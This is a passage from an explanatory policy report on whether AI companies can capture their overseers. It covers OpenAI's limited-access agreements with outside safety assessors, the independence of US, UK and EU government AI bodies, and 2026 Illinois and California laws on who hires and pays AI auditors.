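Apollo has published the most detail about redaction. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

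Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. This is a useful safeguard because refusing then has a downside for the company.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may question. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

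Suppose that ten of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 50 employees at random has about a 40% chance of speaking to at least one of them. If the company chooses the 50, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%. A company that wanted to help would choose the people who know most, but a reader of the assessor's report could not tell whether it had.

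Payment is a smaller concern with METR than with most assessors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments. But companies let METR use their models for free, and NPR quotes METR as acknowledging that this free use and its work on unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them.

Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests independence, but its owners also know how much a future sale to OpenAI might be worth.

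None of the measures that Reuters described would stop an assessor from joining a company soon after reporting on it. A ban on working at two companies at once protects trade secrets but does not restrict later jobs. A cooling-off period would address this gap. Without one, an assessor could at least disclose job talks with a company and stop working on its assessment while the talks continue.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

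Several researchers objected that the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing.

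Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve or reject individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study was narrower than the one METR had proposed, a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for current safety claims.

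The critics are right that the agreements do not provide the promised employee-like access, since assessors can speak only to approved staff and cannot read their messages. But the assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders have rarely been able to study, and Apollo's four months are far longer than SecureBio's four days.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. The agreements therefore leave the Safety and Security Committee's work unexamined. An assessor could find that a safeguard works badly without learning whether anyone had warned the committee before it approved a release.

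### Where influence has already appeared

Most of these facts show only that someone could influence an overseer. Nobody has published evidence that Christiano's former job, Accenture's partnership or Goodfire's possible sale changed a safety decision.

There is better evidence that companies influence what assessors examine and write. OpenAI agreed to a narrower study than METR had proposed. In an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. These limits were disclosed, so a careful reader can allow for them.

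The report on the Hugging Face attack provides the most direct evidence. METR and Redwood Research said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two organisations said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they stood by their findings. But Reuters reports that they acknowledged that fear of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

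By the evaluators' own account, their dependence on access therefore affected the report. This does not prove capture, because nobody has shown that the changes made the report misleading, and OpenAI's comments may have corrected mistakes. Their concern about losing access may even have been reasonable, since a company that stops inviting evaluators will reveal less about its next incident. But when a company can end the relationship, assessors can soften their reports without being threatened.

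A comparison could test how much the hope of being invited back affects what assessors report. METR has evaluated some models in partnership with their developers and others without any company's involvement, but differences in the findings could reflect different models or different access. A better test would give the same model and records to two teams, one that hoped to return the following year and one that had agreed never to work with that company again. If the second team consistently reported more problems that later proved real, the first team's hope of returning would be the likely explanation.

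### Paying assessors from a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that a company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company on their 2025 figures. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

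The Gujarat reform, which also stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, gives some reason to expect this to help. But it would work only if the companies could not withhold their contributions after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, could provide the initial funding. That would be a practical start, but the fund's managers would need secure budgets and a governing board that the companies did not control.

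Purely random assignment may be impractical, because few organisations can examine the training of a leading model. The fund could instead draw from a list of qualified assessors and let a company reject one only for a specific conflict of interest or security problem. Every assessor would work under the same published terms on access and redaction. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests.

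Pooled funding would most help assessors that depend on company fees. It would help METR less, since METR takes no fees but still needs permission to study unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power, and that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. Without a legal duty or a binding contract, a company could still refuse access to the assessor the fund chose.

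## Government bodies that assess and regulate AI

The United States and Britain have public bodies that test AI models, but like private assessors, they rely on the companies' consent. The European Union has given its AI Office legal powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU.

### The US, British and EU bodies compared

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

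| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information, test models and seek changes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year from the government | The EU budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | A legal right |
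| People from industry | Has hired from OpenAI and, for four days, Anthropic | Has hired from OpenAI | Recruits technical specialists; members of its scientific panel must be independent of developers |
| Conflicts of interest | Staff may not work on matters affecting a firm with which they are negotiating a job | Staff may need approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving | Former staff must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid some |

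All three bodies are publicly funded, so none faces the main temptation of Gujarat's old auditors, who needed companies to hire them again. But the US and British bodies need companies to keep sending them models, which gives them the same reason to be tactful that METR acknowledged in its own work.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the US centre. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

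The centre is also small. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion and allocated $10 million of it to the centre. Transformer counts $15 million for this year because it includes half of a two-year loan. By its count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the US centre found. Companies decide what goes into these documents, so this is a rough measure of the two bodies' work, but it suggests that a well-staffed assessor can find a lot even without legal powers.

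The EU AI Office can demand a company's records, but it needs people who can understand them, and it also draws on the industry's knowledge. Developers were among about 1,000 participants who commented on the code of practice, which describes how to comply with the AI Act. They also had separate workshops with the independent experts who wrote the code. Those workshops may have corrected technical mistakes or lowered the code's standards. Comparing the drafts with the companies' comments would help to show which.

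People have moved in both directions between these bodies and the companies. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported in 2024 that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, would be the US body's head of AI safety. Transformer still listed him in that job in mid-2026, shortly before he joined OpenAI's board. Jade Leung, who is the British institute's chief technology officer and advises the prime minister on AI, used to work at OpenAI. These careers alone are not evidence of favours, and the same is true of other officials whom AI companies have hired.

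The conflict-of-interest rules in the table are mostly general rules for public servants. They would apply to an American assessor who was negotiating a job with a company while testing its model, but not to one who only hoped for an offer later. The patent examiners' leniency towards nearby law firms suggests that hoping for a job can be enough to influence an assessor's judgment.

The US centre also has a promotional role. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists five focus areas for it, and the first two are supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy and of American AI abroad. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objects that this role displaces the earlier aim of working with academics and civil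 society as well. She also quotes the instruction in the announcement of the new name to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Minerals Management Service had a similar mix of duties. Unlike that agency, the centre cannot approve or refuse anything, so a conflict between its duties would affect what it tests and publishes.

### The White House and the US centre

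According to AP's November 2026 article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The centre had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. In April the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

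The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An official had been more direct a month before the statement, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. AP also mentions people who think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

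Transformer dates the halt to publication to June, but in July the US and British bodies published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited that assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary. He complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had directed it in its AI plan to study these and publish evaluations as appropriate.

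National security may explain part of the silence. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted that reports of the halt followed an executive order of 2 June. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Budd supported the security work but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

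AP's critics fear both that politics will shape the centre's decisions and that it will mute its findings to please the industry. These are different problems. Under political control, elected leaders or their appointees decide what an agency does, whereas capture requires deliberate action by the industry. Most of the public evidence points to political control:

- The evaluations that Budd and Khanna cite were all of Chinese models, and American companies gain little when the government keeps quiet about a rival's faults.
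- OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.
- Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The export controls also hurt that company.

Companies can still work through politicians, as the oil industry did when it drafted language for an executive order on energy. Transformer names several business leaders among those the president listened to about Mythos and Fable, along with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar. Anthropic's rivals may have benefited from its troubles. OpenAI may have praised the centre because it preferred a federal body without powers to state laws with penalties. To turn these suspicions into a case for capture, someone would need evidence that a company asked for a finding to be changed or withheld, and that the centre did this as a result.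 AP reports fears that this could happen, but no instance of it.

The distinction affects which remedy would work. A longer cooling-off period would not stop a president from removing a director after four days. A law could help more, by giving the centre fixed duties, its director a fixed term and its staff a right to publish. A bill that a House committee took up in June, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

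A reasonable argument for political control is that voters can remove a president but not an independent director. An elected government is entitled to accept more risk than a cautious official would. But voters can only judge that choice if they know what the tests found, so the argument is much weaker when the government also stops the results from being published.

### What experts and newspapers report about capture

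Research on industry influence over AI policy has so far relied mostly on what people say about it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts mainly feared three outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels of influence most often:

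| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influence over which issues policymakers take up) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (influence over what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Information management is close to what other literature on capture calls cognitive capture. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics.

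The interviews predate the second Trump administration and most of the laws now in force, so they are best read as a record of what specialists worried about in 2024. The counts also measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much effect it had. Fifteen people may mention agenda-setting because it is easy to observe, while a few private conversations with an admired scientist may have more effect on a bill. The 17 interviews may not be independent observations either, since specialists in a small field read the same reports and talk to each other.

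In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports. They searched for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

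The classification is useful as a list of places to look. It brings together practices that people usually discuss separately, including political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers and officials owning shares in companies they regulate. But the frequencies depend on what journalists cover. Reporters quote executives' speeches at summits, so arguments against red tape will appear often, while a lobbyist who persuades an official over the phone will not appear at all. An argument against regulation can also be sincere, and sometimes correct, and a company can break copyright law without having captured the copyright office.

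Neither study can establish cause, because neither compares a policy with what it would have been without the industry's influence. Researchers could get closer by matching companies' written requests to changes between drafts of a law. Influence would be hard to deny if, for example, legislators made four of the five changes a company requested, in nearly the company's own words, after experts without industry ties had advised against all four. Researchers would still need to show that the changes made the public worse off.

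### Weaker rules, or rules that keep rivals out

People who accuse AI companies of capture often make opposite complaints. Some say the companies weaken or delay safety rules. Others say the largest companies welcome rules because smaller rivals will struggle to meet them.

The first complaint is about corrosive capture, and there is public evidence that companies attempt it. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves, as Time magazine reported the following year. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own category. OpenAI's argument had some merit, because the risk from such a model depends partly on its use. Many other companies and governments also took part in the negotiations. To support the complaint, a critic would need to show that industry pressure caused the change and that the rule left out protections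 whose benefits would have exceeded their costs.

The second complaint applies Stigler's argument about barriers to entry. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models, and critics replied that a licence would protect OpenAI from newcomers. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $50 million spends 10%.

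Many AI laws exempt smaller firms to avoid creating a barrier to entry. California's main law on frontier models applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold burdens the leading companies first, although it could still discourage a firm from growing past it. The barrier theory would gain support if large developers backed a costly rule that smaller ones opposed, fewer new firms then appeared than in similar markets without the rule, and a cheaper rule would have provided the same safety. It would lose support if large developers fought a rule that their rivals could not afford.

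Both complaints can be true of the same company. It may oppose a rule for years and then, once some rule looks inevitable, lobby for a version that it already meets but its competitors do not.

People in industry also use the word "capture" to argue against regulation. In October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Sacks was an investor in technology companies, some of which stood to gain from lighter rules. Having a financial interest doesn't make his accusation wrong or Anthropic's support for regulation insincere. A charge of capture needs the same evidence whoever makes it, and an investor's wish to avoid a rule deserves as much suspicion as an established company's wish to have one. It can help to check what each person said before they had money at stake.

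### Who hires the auditor under the new state laws

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. All three leave the choice of auditor with the company.

| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | No, not under these laws |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The company that wants the audit |
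| Who pays? | The developer | The company may pay, at market rates |
| Who can remove the auditor? | The developer can hire another for the next audit | The company can go elsewhere, and the state can withdraw the auditor's official status |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | No | No, for organisations designated under SB 813 |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois unique in requiring an independent audit. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and publishing results, according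 to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These audits would cover whether a company follows the rules it has adopted, which OpenAI's four agreements with assessors left out.

A flat fee removes an auditor's most direct incentive to please the developer, but the auditor still hopes to be rehired. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer, and a harsh report would lower its chance of returning next year from 90% to 50%. The report would cost the firm $200,000 in expected profit, even though its fee didn't depend on the findings. Neither state has adopted the random assignment or central payment that Gujarat tested.

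California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can obtain this designation. The agency must consider whether applicants manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports. Designated organisations must report funding changes every year. If they black out part of a report, they must describe and justify the omission and keep the full version for five years.

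The industry will have a say in these criteria because the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Each applicant also proposes its own tests and methods. That may suit a young field in which nobody knows the best tests, but it makes different organisations' reports harder to compare.

The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill changed a great deal before it became law. Early versions let private bodies certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A lenient certifier could then have sold legal protection. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, which makes capturing an auditor less profitable. However, a later draft that a California Assembly committee analysed would have created a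 state commission to write standards for audits. The final law has no such commission, so it leaves more to the auditors' own judgement.

California's AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's AI controls meet state law. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling these audits in the state. They may not take part in an audit if their interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Anyone can report misconduct to the state agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. State-licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements under certain conditions.

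The final law restricts auditors' future jobs less than earlier drafts did. The drafts, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a generous report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. The drafts also barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law replaces that ban with its general test of independence.

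These edits fit the claim that industry weakens safety rules, but the drafts do not show who asked for them. Small audit firms may have objected that a year's ban would prevent them from recruiting specialists. Slightly more is known about who sought changes in Illinois. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, the state's emergency agency and an advocacy group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $3 million per violation. Clearer qualifications could make audits better, while the delay and the ban on private lawsuits reduce pressure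 on developers. Each group's letters to legislators would show which changes it wanted.
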